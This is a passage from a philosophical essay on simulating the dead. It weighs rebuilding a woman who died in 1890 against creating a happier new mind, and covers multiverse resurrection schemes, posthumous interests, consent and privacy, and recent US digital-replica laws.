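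The totals balance because the example has one Smith for every Simpson. If the friend were instead Smith in 90% of the universes and Simpson in 10%, and every Bob flipped a fair coin, Smith's measure would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and Simpson's would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. To keep both measures unchanged, every Bob would have to use a generator that picks Smith 90% of the time. Bob would therefore need to know how common Smiths are among the friends who would have left him with these memories. He might find that out for a surname, but nobody has such figures for the millions of other details that make up a mind.

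Restoring the dead in the right proportions reunites fewer friends than always choosing Smith. With a generator that produces Smith 90% of the time and Simpson 10%, 82% of the Bobs get back the friend they lost (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they all chose Smith, 90% would, but no Simpson would ever come back.

A commenter on *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausual cooperation*, an earlier post in which Turchin set out the idea, raised a more basic objection. The same person will have agreed to resurrection in some universes and forbidden it in others, so the commenter doubted that all the versions of him could be parties to one deal. The commenter added that the contradictions would disappear if personal identity required a continuous biography or causal history, but then the method wouldn't work. Turchin answered that the known facts about the dead man do reach the new mind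 through a causal chain.

That answer covers only the part of John that Bob remembers. The second Bob's Smith has no causal link to the Smith who died in the first universe, and even on the most permissive theory Parfit describes, a match without such a link is not the same person. Turchin needs a theory on which the right pattern is enough, and he has one, because his test of identity is whether someone could tell from his own experience that he was a copy. Readers who don't accept that theory have no reason to think the deal brings anybody back.

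### Random lives instead of random minds

A user called MakoYass raised a different problem under the same post. The features of a real person depend on one another because they come from one life. A generator that chose each feature separately might produce a Berta who speaks perfect French but has never met a French speaker, and who remembers years of piano lessons but can't find middle C. Inconsistent combinations of features far outnumber consistent ones, so most of the generator's minds would belong to people who could never have lived. Simulating whole human histories and taking the minds from those would solve this, and MakoYass imagined using several billion stars for a billion years to do it.

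Turchin responded with a fourth repair, randomising the life instead of the mind. If nobody knows John's surname, the generator picks one before his simulated life begins, and he grows up with it, so his memories automatically agree with each other. Each universe has to run only one history, which Turchin guessed would take less than a thousand years and a small fraction of one star's energy.

A commenter in the thread pointed out that a random history could also be a very unlikely one. To return the dead in the right proportions, the generator has to produce each kind of life about as often as people really lived it, which is the same problem as the 90% of Smiths on a much larger scale.

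Matching the surviving records is also difficult. If Anna's childhood is random, most versions of it will lead to a woman whose letters differ from the original's surviving letters from 1880. The engineers could discard those women and try again, but they would have to run a great many lives to get one Anna. They could instead nudge each life towards the letters, as Turchin's plan allows, but this would change the odds and might give her a motive she would never otherwise have had.

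### Reviving everyone who could have lived

Enough computing power would remove the need to guess. In *The Physics of Immortality*, the physicist Frank Tipler imagined a universe that ends by collapsing, which supplies practically unlimited energy for computation. As Turchin and Chernyakov describe the plan, a superintelligence called Omega would simulate every possible human history, including everyone who ever lived. They report that Tipler's upper limit on the number of possible humans has at least 10^70 digits, and say that one visible universe would not have enough computing power to simulate that many. The plan also needs the universe to collapse, but astronomers have found since 1998 that its expansion is speeding up.

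*Resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem*, an online essay, describes a similar method without the cosmology. A computer would list all possible human minds, much as it could list all three-digit binary numbers. The list would include Archimedes, trillions of slightly different versions of him, people who have not been born yet and people who never will be. According to the essay, the computer would have to be vastly larger than the universe, which doesn't have the resources to generate even every possible 200-page book. The essay proposes searching a smaller set, such as the Greeks of the third century BC who could have invented the Archimedean spiral.

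A complete list of minds would include Anna and Berta, and neither file would record whether its owner had ever lived. If Omega could run every mind on the list, nobody would have to choose between them. With less computing power, somebody would have to choose, and they couldn't tell from the list alone which entries were people who had lived and died.

In *Forever for All* (2000), the late R. Michael Perry, who worked for the cryonics organisation Alcor, argued that all possible histories are in some sense real and that things which are exactly alike share an identity. Together, these principles imply that a perfect replica of a dead person is that person, no matter who makes it or where.

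In his talk *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, Perry (2013) explained how this might work in practice. He doubted that anyone could trace the atoms of the dead back through history. He proposed instead that the makers fill gaps in the records with informed guesses, reconstructing everyone at once so that people's memories agreed with the records and with each other. He estimated that an object the size of a nine-mile-wide asteroid could store the results. He especially hoped to revive his parents, and thought that a version of them that fitted all the surviving records would be authentic.

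Perry's reason was that exact copies of him exist in many universes, and that he exists wherever they do, not in just one universe. The copies all have the same records, but their parents differ in ways the records don't show. He compared the lost facts to the result of a coin toss that someone covers and erases before looking. If they toss the coin again, both results still occur somewhere.

This may be right about the son, but it doesn't work for the father. Suppose the father was secretly afraid of water. The son's copies include sons of fearful fathers and sons of fearless ones, but the father knew he was afraid. If the makers guess wrongly, the man who wakes up is at best the father of someone in another universe, and the fearful man has to hope that a son elsewhere guesses differently. Perry partly acknowledged this when he told his listeners that he could see their faces but not their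 thoughts, so they weren't spread over the same universes as he was.

### Whether Berta has an original too

If John Simpson, who came from a coin toss, counts as somebody brought back to life, then so does Berta. Turchin and Chernyakov accept this, and say that any random person would be the resurrection of someone who lived in a parallel world. Turchin went further in the comments on his post, saying that creating new people, reviving past ones and giving life to all possible minds would be "approximately the same action".

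A commenter on Cannell's *Resurrection through simulation* used the same idea in 2012 to argue against giving the dead priority. Applied to Anna and Berta, the argument goes like this:

1. Everyone who could have lived has lived somewhere.
2. Berta could have lived.
3. So a woman exactly like Berta, with a real town and a real family, has lived somewhere.
4. Therefore, the fact that a mind once existed is no reason to make Anna instead of Berta.

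The first premise is speculative. An infinite universe need not contain everything possible, just as an infinite row of digits need not contain a seven. Someone who gives the premise an even chance should therefore keep half the weight they put on Anna's having existed, assuming that Anna matches the original. The second premise depends on how carefully the makers worked. If Berta remembers piano lessons but can't play, perhaps no life could have produced her. The commenter allowed for a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance from the random motion of matter. Such a brain could match even a badly made Berta, but it would be a strange original, since it would only seem to remember the town, as she does.

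Several people in the thread replied that minds with no causal connection to us don't matter here. One compared the question to paving over a forest, where we consider the people who live nearby but not the forest-loving machines that presumably exist somewhere in an infinite universe. Another thought we ignore the machines only because our decision can't affect them. The first answered that people think it wrong to ruin the reputation of the dead, who will never find out.

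Neither example involves creating somebody who is exactly like the distant being. If having the right pattern is enough to make someone the same person, then making Berta brings a dead woman here, even though she lived somewhere we could never reach. If being the same person also requires a causal link, then Berta is nobody's continuation, and Anna may be the original, at least as far as the records reach. In that case the reply succeeds, but Turchin's deal fails, because the Smith in the other universe has no link to the Smith who died in this one. So nobody can both rely on other universes to bring Anna back and prefer her to Berta on the ground that only Anna has lived before.

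Another reply was that people from our own past appear more often in the pasts of worlds like ours. This is plausible for Anna's original. But engineers with thin records would almost certainly fail to recreate her, and the woman they built might be no more common than Berta. It is also hard to see why being common should count in someone's favour. A commenter asked whether parents who could choose their child's temperament should choose by how common each temperament is in the universe rather than by how well the child's life would go. The answer was that a new baby is different, because resurrection gives people who died some redress for their deaths. But if Berta has a distant original, that woman presumably died too.

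The argument about a very large universe could also lead to conclusions we should reject. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a view called Ignore-Copies, on which running an exact copy of a happy or painful experience adds no happiness or pain to the world. Someone in the 2012 thread held a similar view and concluded that if all minds already exist somewhere, nothing matters. On this view, making Anna would do no good, because a happy Anna already exists, but torturing her would do no harm either. That is a good reason to reject the view, or at least to care about the proportion of futures that contain suffering, as the same commenter suggested. Either way, Anna's happiness and Berta's would count equally.

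The best reply in the thread was that the makers are choosing between two versions of their own future, one with people they love in it and one without. That argument holds whether or not Berta has an original. A widower who learned that a woman exactly like his wife was living in another galaxy would still miss his wife, and if he could bring one woman back, he would not choose at random. Turchin and Chernyakov make a similar point about a mother, who would not accept a child who only looked like her own.

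Perry reached a similar conclusion. He thought that other sets of revived people were possible besides the one that fits our records, but that we might "specially bond" with that one. If so, the bond is the reason to choose Anna, and it is a reason only for people who have the bond or who care about those who do. Her great-grandson may have it. If the woman who died in 1890 had left a trunk full of letters but no family, Anna would have no such advantage unless somebody had read the letters and become fond of her.

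## What the dead can claim for and against being rebuilt

The woman who died in 1890 may also have written in the trunk of letters that she would give anything to see the next century, or that she hoped nobody would ever disturb her again. If such wishes still count, they could be a reason to make Anna or a reason not to, even when nobody alive is fond of her. No such reason could apply to Berta, because she has no original.

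### A second life as redress

A post on an internet forum proposes that a rich future society rebuild people who died young or lived in misery and give them a second life under good conditions, to make up for what they went through. The author normally cares only about total happiness, and on that view it doesn't matter whether the happy person is Anna or Berta. But the author also feels strongly that someone who lost most of her life to murder or disease, or spent it suffering, ought to have another chance.

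The author suggests that a rebuilding succeeds if the original, after examining the new mind at length, would probably say that she recognised herself in it. To meet this test, the makers would run many different minds that all fit the evidence. The author guesses that a thousand to a million would be enough for someone alive today with a large digital footprint, but admits the numbers are made up. People who left neither writing nor DNA might need far more.

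Since the original is dead, the makers can only predict whether she would recognise the copy as herself, and they have to base that prediction on the same records they used to build it. Nearly any copy that fits the records will therefore seem to pass. Even her own answer might not be reliable. A vain man may recognise himself most readily in a version cleverer than he was, and many people think a recording of their own voice sounds like someone else.

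A commenter doubted that this could work without very detailed brain scans. As with the grandfather, running a million candidates can make up for only a little missing information. The commenter added that even if the makers did produce the right mind, they couldn't tell which one it was.

That second point matters even if the first is too pessimistic. Suppose the makers run a million women and one of them is the original, enjoying her second life. The other 999,999 are new people who resemble her, and they need homes and friends too. Almost all the effort has gone to people whom nobody had wronged. It may still be worthwhile if they are happy, but the makers could have made a million happy women without using her records.

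The author also suspects that hard lives gave many people personalities that get in the way of happiness, and expects they would choose to change. Forty years of poverty, for example, might have made a woman suspicious of everyone. If the makers build her that way, the original would recognise her, but she may not enjoy her new life much. If they make her trusting from the start, she may be happy but fail the test. They could avoid this by building her as she was and letting her change gradually, as someone might after moving to a safer town.

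Murder differs from disease because people owe redress for wrongs, and nobody wronged a woman who caught tuberculosis. Suppose instead that she worked in a mill and died in a fire after the owner locked the doors to stop people slipping out early. The company still exists and wants to make amends. It can't do that by making Berta, just as a man who owes his neighbour ten pounds can't settle the debt by giving the money to a stranger who would enjoy it more. So if making Anna can redress the wrong, that is a reason to choose her even when Berta would be happier. But this reason applies mainly to the company, because people with no connection to the mill could only do the woman a kindness, and they could do Berta one instead.

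### Whether anything can be good or bad for the dead

The company may no longer owe the woman anything, because she is dead. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it has come we no longer exist. The same argument seems to apply to anything that happens after death. A woman who no longer exists can't lose anything or be compensated.

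Most people don't behave as if they believed this. Burkett (2026) points out in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?* that most of us think it would be wrong to cremate someone who had asked for burial. Whether the cremation harms the dead person depends on what makes a life go well or badly. Burkett considers the question under the termination thesis, that people stop existing when they die. He describes hedonism as the view that something is bad for a person only if it causes her pain. On that view nothing can harm the dead, because they no longer exist to feel pain.

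Desire theory holds that something is bad for a person if it frustrates her desires, even if she never knows. Burkett imagines that his students make fun of him behind his back and he never finds out. He wants their respect and doesn't have it, which is bad for him even though he never feels hurt. If he can be worse off without feeling anything, perhaps a dead person can too.

If a woman dies on Monday and her family cremates her on Friday against her wishes, it is still hard to say when the cremation harms her. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg, two American philosophers writing in the 1980s, answered that the victim is the living woman, as she was before she died. She had an interest in what would happen to her body, and Friday's cremation makes it true that this interest was going to fail. The cremation doesn't have to change the past to do this, just as a writer's death in 1890 can make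 a letter from 1889 her last without physically changing the letter. The cremated woman's wish about her body is a posthumous interest, one that people can serve or set back after her death.

But desire theory needs some limit on which desires count, because people change their minds. Burkett once trained to be a lawyer and is now a philosopher, and his old desire doesn't make his present career bad for him. Counting only a person's latest desire also causes problems. Someone might want cremation all her life and switch to burial in her last five minutes, or switch every day and happen to die on a burial day. Some philosophers therefore count a desire only if the person still has it when the thing desired happens. Burkett notes that this rules out posthumous harm, since the dead desire nothing.

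That limit seems stricter than necessary. Burkett's wish to practise law stopped mattering because he gave it up. The woman in the mill may have died still wanting her daughter to go to school. If past desires count until the person abandons them, Burkett's career is no misfortune, and the woman's wish still counts after her death. Somebody who changed her mind daily about whether to be buried had no settled wish, so her family can bury her or not without wronging her.

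Burkett's main example is the actor Val Kilmer, who died in 2025 and appears through generative AI in the film *As Deep as the Grave*. The film-makers cast him five years before his death, but he became too ill to film a single scene. According to the director, Coerte Vorhees, Kilmer's family said he really wanted to be part of it. He had also helped create an AI-powered speaking voice for his role in *Top Gun: Maverick*. On desire theory, then, the film doesn't seem to harm him and may even benefit him.

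When Kilmer took the part, he presumably wanted to act in the film. Wanting software to perform with his face is a different wish, though his enthusiasm for the voice makes it plausible. The evidence also comes from people who wanted the film to go ahead. They may be right about him, but when nobody can check, it is easy to treat a wish for one thing as permission for another. The woman in the mill surely wanted to go on living, but it doesn't follow that she wanted Anna.

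### Whether redress reaches the victim

If Anna is the woman from the mill, she receives the company's amends herself. Like a prisoner whom a court releases after discovering its mistake, she can use both the money and the years ahead of her. The company hardly needs a theory of posthumous interests, because Epicurus's argument is about people who don't exist, and she would exist again.

If Anna is only a likeness, her good fortune isn't the dead woman's. A railway that crushed a man's legs couldn't make amends by giving his identical twin a seaside holiday, unless the injured man wanted his brother to have one. Likewise, creating Anna benefits the dead woman only if it fulfils something the dead woman wanted. Many people have no such wish. In the argument about Olga, gjm did not care at all whether somebody slightly like him would exist in 200 years.

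She may have had other wishes, but most of what a mill worker might have wanted doesn't require creating a new mind. If she wanted everyone to know that the owner locked the doors, the company can open its archives and admit it. Anna would be a poor witness, because her memories of the fire are the engineers' guesses about it. She also couldn't accept an apology on the dead woman's behalf, because if she is somebody else, the company never locked her in and she has nothing to forgive.

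Parfit's view of survival offers a way around this problem, because it implies that a perfect reconstruction of Anna would provide most of the redress even if she were strictly a different person. But a mill worker is unlikely to have left enough diaries for a reconstruction that accurate.

The people with the strongest claims to redress are often those who left the fewest records. A slave whose owner wrote down only a first name and a price left engineers almost nothing to match, and so did a baby who died in a workhouse. A wealthy lawyer who kept a diary for sixty years left them far more. Redress by reconstruction would therefore work best for the people who needed it least, and for the others it would mostly produce invented people with the victims' names.

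### Refusing to come back

Suppose the trunk contains a letter in which the woman says she has had enough of life and never wants anyone to bring her back. Turchin, who wants to resurrect everyone by simulating the past, has several answers for people like her.

Turchin considers people who killed themselves or grew tired of living. He thinks most of the problems that make people want to die, such as humiliation, unrequited love and intense pain, could have solutions. In extreme cases, he would split the person. He regards a mind as a collection of parts with different goals, not all of which want to die. Engineers would put the parts that want to live into one personality and those that want to disappear into another, then turn the second one off.

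It is reasonable not to take every such wish as final. Doctors resuscitate people who have attempted suicide, and many of those people are later glad. A letter written in one terrible week is also weaker evidence of what someone wanted than an opinion she held calmly for thirty years. But splitting goes well beyond giving someone a second chance. Almost everyone who makes a hard decision has some inclination the other way. A woman who turns down a proposal may be fond of the man, but she took that fondness into account when she said no, and it doesn't entitle him to marry the part of her that feels it.

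The procedure also seems to violate her request from the start, because the engineers need a model of her whole mind before they can divide it. The half they keep may not be her. If weariness was central to her character by the end of her life, a cheerful version without it would resemble her less than an ordinary reconstruction would.

For people who object to any simulation of themselves, Turchin suggests a stand-in. Wherever such a person would appear in someone else's simulated life, a non-player character would take their place, like a shopkeeper in a video game. Because the character speaks but has no experiences, this respects the person's wish not to live again. It works well for someone who appears only briefly, such as a woman who once passed through town on a train.

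A stand-in that isn't conscious works less well for a wife who objected to being rebuilt. Her simulated husband would live with it for forty years, and it would have to argue, grieve and remember as she did. A program that could do all that might have to be conscious. If it weren't, he would be sharing his life with something that had no experiences, and he would never know. The stand-in would also use her likeness, and perhaps her letters, and she may have objected to that too.

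Turchin has another argument about someone who refuses to be rebuilt because she fears that a hostile AI might torture her. He says refusing only makes this outcome more likely, since a hostile AI will ignore her refusal. He would therefore follow what she would have wanted if she had understood this, not what she wrote. Suppose friendly AIs would make nine copies of her and a hostile AI would make one. If the friendly AIs honour her refusal, only the hostile AI's copy is left, and its share of her copies rises from 10% to 100%. Turchin thinks this matters because the shares determine where she should expect to find herself. But one copy suffers in either case, so someone who simply wants as few copies of herself as possible to suffer has no reason to withdraw her refusal. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who refused for religious reasons or because she thought one life was enough.

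It is reasonable to ask what someone would have wanted with better information, as relatives do for unconscious patients. But this method should be able to overturn consent as well as refusal, or it isn't a way of finding out what the dead wanted. For example, a man who left instructions for his revival might have torn them up if he had known he would wake in a museum.

Turchin's plan for filling gaps in the records at random includes a simpler suggestion. The model would have a setting for whether the person wants resurrection, and the engineers wouldn't run any mind that had it set to "false". This respects the refusals they know about. But when the records don't show what someone wanted, it produces only people who welcome revival. If three in ten people in 1890 would have refused, all ten of the minds built to match them would still be willing. Anna's gratitude therefore wouldn't be evidence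 that the original would have agreed.

How much a refusal should count also depends on who Anna is. If she is the original, making her forces a woman to live again after she refused to, and only a very good reason could justify that. If she is a likeness, making her is more like painting a portrait of a woman who asked never to be painted, which is disrespectful but less serious. Makers who aren't sure should take into account that she might be the original.

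Either way, the old refusal doesn't settle how people should treat Anna once she is running. If she wants to go on living, nobody may switch her off because of a letter from 1890, even if she wrote it. The refusal is a reason against making Anna, but not against reconstructing people in general, since the woman's neighbour may have begged for another life.

### Letters, journals and hair

Even someone who would like to live again might object to engineers reading the private papers needed to rebuild them. The conductor Fredric Kurzweil, who escaped from Austria in 1938 and died in 1970, saved everything after he reached the United States, including personal journals and letters from other people. *Chatbots of the dead*, by Kurzweil and Story, describes how his son Ray and granddaughter Amy digitised his writing in 2018. Ray used it to build "Fredbot", a chatbot that answered questions with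 sentences Fredric had actually written. Amy, who was born after he died and co-wrote the essay, could have a sort of conversation with him.

Fredbot could repeat only what the original Fred had written. Anna could reveal much more, because her makers would also infer things the original never wrote down, perhaps that she didn't love her husband. The great-grandson could ask about it over dinner. If Anna is the original, she can refuse to answer him, although the engineers already know. If she is somebody else, a stranger now has the dead woman's secrets. And if the engineers inferred wrongly, Anna will sincerely describe a happy marriage as miserable, and the family may believe her.

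Other people lose privacy too. The trunk includes letters from the woman's sister, who never agreed to their use, and the DNA in a lock of hair carries information about living descendants. Berta's makers could avoid this by working from general knowledge of the period, or by combining records from so many people that nobody could recognise any of them in her.

Kurzweil and Story compare a chatbot of a dead person to an actor in participatory theatre, who conveys something about a real person without replacing him. They think many critics wrongly assume that the chatbot is meant as a replacement. They add that there is no single right way to play the part, since a man writes his cover letters and his letters home in different voices. This seems a sensible way to use a chatbot, but it doesn't help with Anna, because an actor has a life outside the part and she doesn't.

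People who doubt that the dead have interests can still have reason to protect the privacy of the dead and respect their refusals, because living people care about what will happen to their own diaries. If they expect engineers to search them for material, some will burn them and others will write with the engineers in mind. A society that respects the wishes of its dead spares the living this worry. The woman of 1890 can't have worried about simulations, but people who see what happens to her letters may start to worry about their own.

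### What the law protected in late 2026

New York and California now regulate digital copies of dead people differently from invented digital people. Their laws concern images, voices and performances, not conscious minds. Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) describes New York's two laws, both from December 2025.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) covers digital replicas of dead performers, which are computer-generated representations that people can readily identify as a particular individual. The performer must have lived in New York at death and regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Anyone who knowingly uses an unauthorised replica of such a person in a film, a recording or a live musical performance is liable to the rights holders for at least $2,000, plus profits from the use.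 Under the previous version, a producer could avoid liability by putting a clear disclaimer in the credits and advertisements, but now the producer needs consent.

Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) lists exceptions for news, satire, documentaries and biographical works. Another exception covers dead performers who appear as themselves, even in partly fictionalised works, but it doesn't apply to live music. So a studio could apparently use a dead singer's replica to play her in a film about her life without permission, but would need permission to cast the replica as a detective.

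The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers invented people, which it calls "synthetic performers". These are digital creations that give the impression of a human performer but are not recognisable as any real one. Advertisers who know that an advertisement contains one must say so conspicuously. The law exempts audio advertisements, and advertisements for films and similar works if the performer appears in the same way in the work itself. It took effect on 9 June 2026, and according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), the duty applies whether or not the advertisement is otherwise misleading.

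California has a similar pair of laws. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024), which covers the dead, amends a statute that already protected a dead personality's name and likeness in advertising for 70 years after death. Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* explains that people now also need the rights holder's consent to use a digital replica of the dead person in an audiovisual work or sound recording. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA says this removed earlier exemptions for film and television. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) announced the other law, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026. It requires a notice such as "no human performer is depicted". According to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 1050*, it covers artificial voices as well as figures, but not performers based on an identifiable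 real person.

| | Replica of a dead person | Invented performer |
|---|---|---|
| What New York requires | The rights holder's consent, for films, recordings and live music | A notice in advertisements, except audio ones |
| Penalty in New York | At least $2,000, plus profits and possibly punitive damages | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| What California requires | The rights holder's consent, for audiovisual works and sound recordings | A notice in video and audio advertisements |
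| Penalty in California | $10,000 or more | The remedies for false advertising, and withdrawal or correction of the advertisement |
| Who can refuse | Heirs, or whoever else holds the rights | Nobody |

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). At the end of September, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, according to *A Property in His Face*, in the newsletter Locke Step. Senator Ted Cruz objected that the exception for parody and satire left too much to technology companies. Such a rule would not help Berta, because an invented performer portrays no real person. At the state level, Skadden warns that New York's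 two laws could face a federal challenge after an executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025.

The stated purposes of these laws have little to do with the simulations. The California Legislature's *AB 1836* is intended to protect intellectual property from exploitation. SAG-AFTRA helped draft SB 1050, according to The Straits Times' *New California law mandates AI performer disclosure in ads*, and Newsom said Californians deserve to know when the person selling them something "isn't a person at all". An analysis by the California State Assembly says the bill isn't meant to restrict the creation of synthetic content. So the rules on replicas mostly protect the people being copied and their heirs, and the rules on synthetic performers protect audiences and the human actors who compete for the work.

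Neither state's replica law would give much protection to the woman of 1890, who was not a performer and died well over 70 years ago. But suppose Anna's original was a singer who died in New York in 2026, and a nightclub wants to put Anna on stage. The replica law requires the club to get permission from the singer's heirs, but not from Anna. If Anna wants to sing and the heirs say no, they may be able to stop the show, even if she really is the woman who made the songs famous. Berta can appear in an advertisement without her own permission or anyone else's, as long as a caption tells viewers that she isn't human. These rules are harmless while the performers are software that feels nothing, but if Anna and Berta were conscious, both would need laws that don't yet exist.

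The replica laws also don't directly protect a dead person's refusal. In New York, the rights pass to others like any other property, so an heir can license a replica that a dead singer would have hated. The rights end if she left them to nobody and has no surviving relatives of the kinds the law lists, even if she firmly refused to be replicated. She could leave them to a friend who promises never to license them, but a direct ban is harder. Experts quoted in Mind Matters' *Will you become a chatbot for grieving relatives?* say that writing "no AI resurrections" into a will is still complicated, and that some people may not honour it.

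## Reviving the dead or making new, happier people

Most of the dead left no instructions about revival. Suppose the woman who died in 1890 left none, so her wishes don't settle whether to make Anna. Suppose also that a society has the computing power for only one more mind, and can make either Anna or Berta, who would have the better life. The earlier examples mostly assumed that the two women would be equally happy, so that they differed only in origin. If Berta would be happier, anyone who still prefers to make Anna has to say how much happiness they would give up for her.

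### Why Berta could be happier

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why designers might be able to make minds much happier than humans. Evolution selected human pleasure and pain for their effect on reproduction, not happiness. Boredom dulls most pleasures. Pain may also be more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, whereas no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much. A designer could leave out the boredom, or make some pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

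Anna's makers can't do much of this. Faster hardware would help both women by letting them fit more years of thought into each calendar year. But Anna has to get bored when the original would have, and worry about money as the original did. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind risk destroying personal identity.

A happier life isn't always a better one. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, designers could easily produce one by making someone whose only wish is for a particular red button to be pressed once, an example from Shulman and Bostrom. Few people would think her life better than Anna's. A commenter on Cannell's *Resurrection through simulation* would rather create a child who became a hermit and studied nature through many hardships than one who lived in perfect passive bliss. We can assume that Berta's life is better on whichever account of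 a good life is correct. She has friends and interesting work, and worries less than Anna would.

### Two minds that don't exist yet

A critic of Cannell's post argued that even if a revived person's later joy outweighed the suffering involved in recreating them, it would be better still to create new kinds of people who never had to suffer. Another commenter asked why new people should have priority over those who exist already. The critic replied that the makers aren't choosing between an existing person and a new one. Both minds would be new, and one would simply have a better design. The argument for Berta is then:

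1. Before the makers start work, neither Anna nor Berta exists.
2. Anyone choosing which new person to create should choose the one who would have the better life, other things equal.
3. So the makers should choose Berta, other things equal.

The impersonal total view supports the second premise directly, because a better life adds more welfare. Bostrom includes a similar idea, procreative beneficence, among his principles for creating artificial minds. On this principle, creators have a pro tanto reason (one that other reasons can outweigh) to select the possible being whose life they expect to be most worth living. Bostrom says they ought to do so if the candidates would bring the same benefits and disadvantages to the creators and everyone else. If Anna would delight her great-grandson and Berta would delight nobody in particular, the makers still have a reason to choose Berta, but it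 doesn't follow that they ought to.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem shows why the second premise is attractive. In his example, a 14-year-old girl has a baby and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child with a better start. The boy can't say that she made him worse off, since he would otherwise never have existed and his life is worth living. Yet most people think she had a reason to wait. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead.

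If Anna is somebody new, the same reasoning applies to her. She would have no complaint against her makers, and neither would Berta, who would never exist. But the makers would have chosen not to create Berta, whose life would have been better, and all they would have gained from the records is Anna's resemblance to the person recorded.

The first premise is less secure. Anna's program doesn't exist before the makers write it, but if Anna is the original, the person it runs has already lived. A defender of revival made this point in the thread by suggesting that we think four-dimensionally and treat past times as just as real as the present. On this view, the dead woman has a place in our universe and Berta doesn't. Bostrom describes potential beings as those who don't exist now and never will unless we bring them into existence. It is unclear whether this includes the dead woman. She won't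 exist again unless somebody revives her, but it would be strange to call her merely potential when she has already lived.

### One long life or two lives

If Anna is the original, Parfit's suggestion about equal numbers of people doesn't apply, because only making Berta would increase the number of people who ever live. Making Anna would extend the life of someone who has already lived.

Suppose the original's first life was worth 30, on a scale where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Anna's would be worth another 60, and Berta's 80. If the makers choose Anna, there is one person, whose life is worth 90 in total. If they choose Berta, there are two people, with lives worth 30 and 80. Choosing Berta therefore produces more total welfare (110 instead of 90) but less per person (55 instead of 90).

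The defender of revival thought that creating people from scratch was far worse than resurrecting people who had lived, even if resurrection involved some suffering. One of the defender's objections to the total view involved a woman who could have either one healthy child or unhealthy triplets. If each triplet's life would be half as good as the healthy child's, the total view implies that having the triplets is better, which most people would find hard to accept. The defender proposed instead that a small population with more welfare per person is generally better than a large one with less, even if the large one has more welfare in total. This principle favours Anna if she is the original.

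But the triplets example doesn't show that the makers should reject Berta. Each triplet is worse off than the healthy child would have been, whereas Berta would be better off than Anna. Someone can think the woman should have the healthy child and still think it's worth adding a very good life to the world.

The defender and the critic agreed that personal identity consists only of facts about memory, character and so on. The critic took this as a reason to stop caring about identity. The defender, who had always cared about those facts, proposed that sets of experiences linked by memory and personality are better than unlinked ones, even if they contain somewhat less happiness. When the critic called this arbitrary, the defender answered that pain and pleasure are both brain states, but nobody thinks it arbitrary to care which one they have.

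That is a fair answer, but caring about links between experiences doesn't give Anna much of an advantage. Berta's experiences would be linked from one day to the next as closely as Anna's. Anna's links may also reach back to before 1890, but anyone who values those earlier links has to explain why they are worth so much more than the thousands that both women would have.

### Whether one person can replace another

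The defender also objected that, on the total view, there would be nothing wrong with somebody's death if an equally happy person took their place. Peter Singer made this replaceability problem well known in *Practical Ethics*. If a farmer painlessly kills an animal that has had a pleasant life and breeds another just like it, the total view implies that the second animal makes up for the loss of the first. Singer was willing to accept something like this for animals with no sense of their own future, but thought it much harder to accept for beings who see themselves as existing over time and want to go on living.

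Anna and Berta are both beings of that sort. Once Anna is running, nobody may switch her off to make room for a happier Berta, and most people would think an ethical theory that allowed it was mistaken. The critic suggested that the total view could avoid allowing it, because everyone would be frightened in a society that didn't place a high value on keeping people alive. But a secret killing would frighten nobody and would still be wrong. The fear also gives little reason to favor Anna before she exists, because people are already used to a society that doesn't revive the dead.

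Turchin argues for revival by comparing it to caring for the sick. He imagines the objection that his project would waste resources on maladapted people who need expensive rehabilitation, when the money could pay for healthy new people. He replies that societies care for disabled and terminally ill people even though it would be much cheaper to create embryos and pay surrogate mothers to have healthy babies.

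This is a good reply to anybody who thinks the larger total always wins. Nobody would close a cancer ward because a maternity clinic produced more years of happiness per pound. But the cancer patients are alive, and the woman from 1890 isn't. We can make the comparison closer by considering patients who are less and less present:

- A man under anaesthetic isn't aware of anything, but he is plainly a patient, and his surgeon shouldn't abandon him for the sake of a happier baby.
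- A man in a deep coma may have no experiences for years. If a treatment would wake him, it would be for his benefit.
- A woman whose body is in a cryonics facility may be dead. If doctors could repair her brain and she woke up remembering her life, it would be natural to say they had rescued her.
- The woman from 1890 has no brain to repair. Making Anna rescues her only if a person can survive as a trunk of letters.

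If Anna can survive that way, Turchin's comparison gives the makers a strong reason to choose her, because Berta's extra happiness would no more justify leaving Anna dead than it would justify leaving the man in his coma. If she can't, there is no one to revive. Making either woman would then be like having a baby, and Berta would be the happier one. Turchin's comparison therefore supports choosing Anna only to the extent that we already think the rebuilt woman would be the original Anna.

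### Caring more about people who are closer

In *Resurrection through simulation*, Cannell argues from what people value. He says they typically value themselves most, then their family, then people they have known, then members of their own group and people vaguely like them. He pictures possible people as a landscape that peaks at oneself and falls away with distance, and he expects people who can create minds to favour those nearer the peak. He therefore ranks particular ancestors above vaguely historical people, and both above people in general.

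The ranking doesn't follow from the observation. If everyone cares most about their own relatives, we can predict that the great-grandson will choose Anna, but it doesn't follow that a stranger should agree with him. The argument would also allow makers to favour people of their own nationality, because in Cannell's landscape people care less about those outside their own group. This may describe human beings accurately, but it would be an ugly rule for deciding who gets to live.

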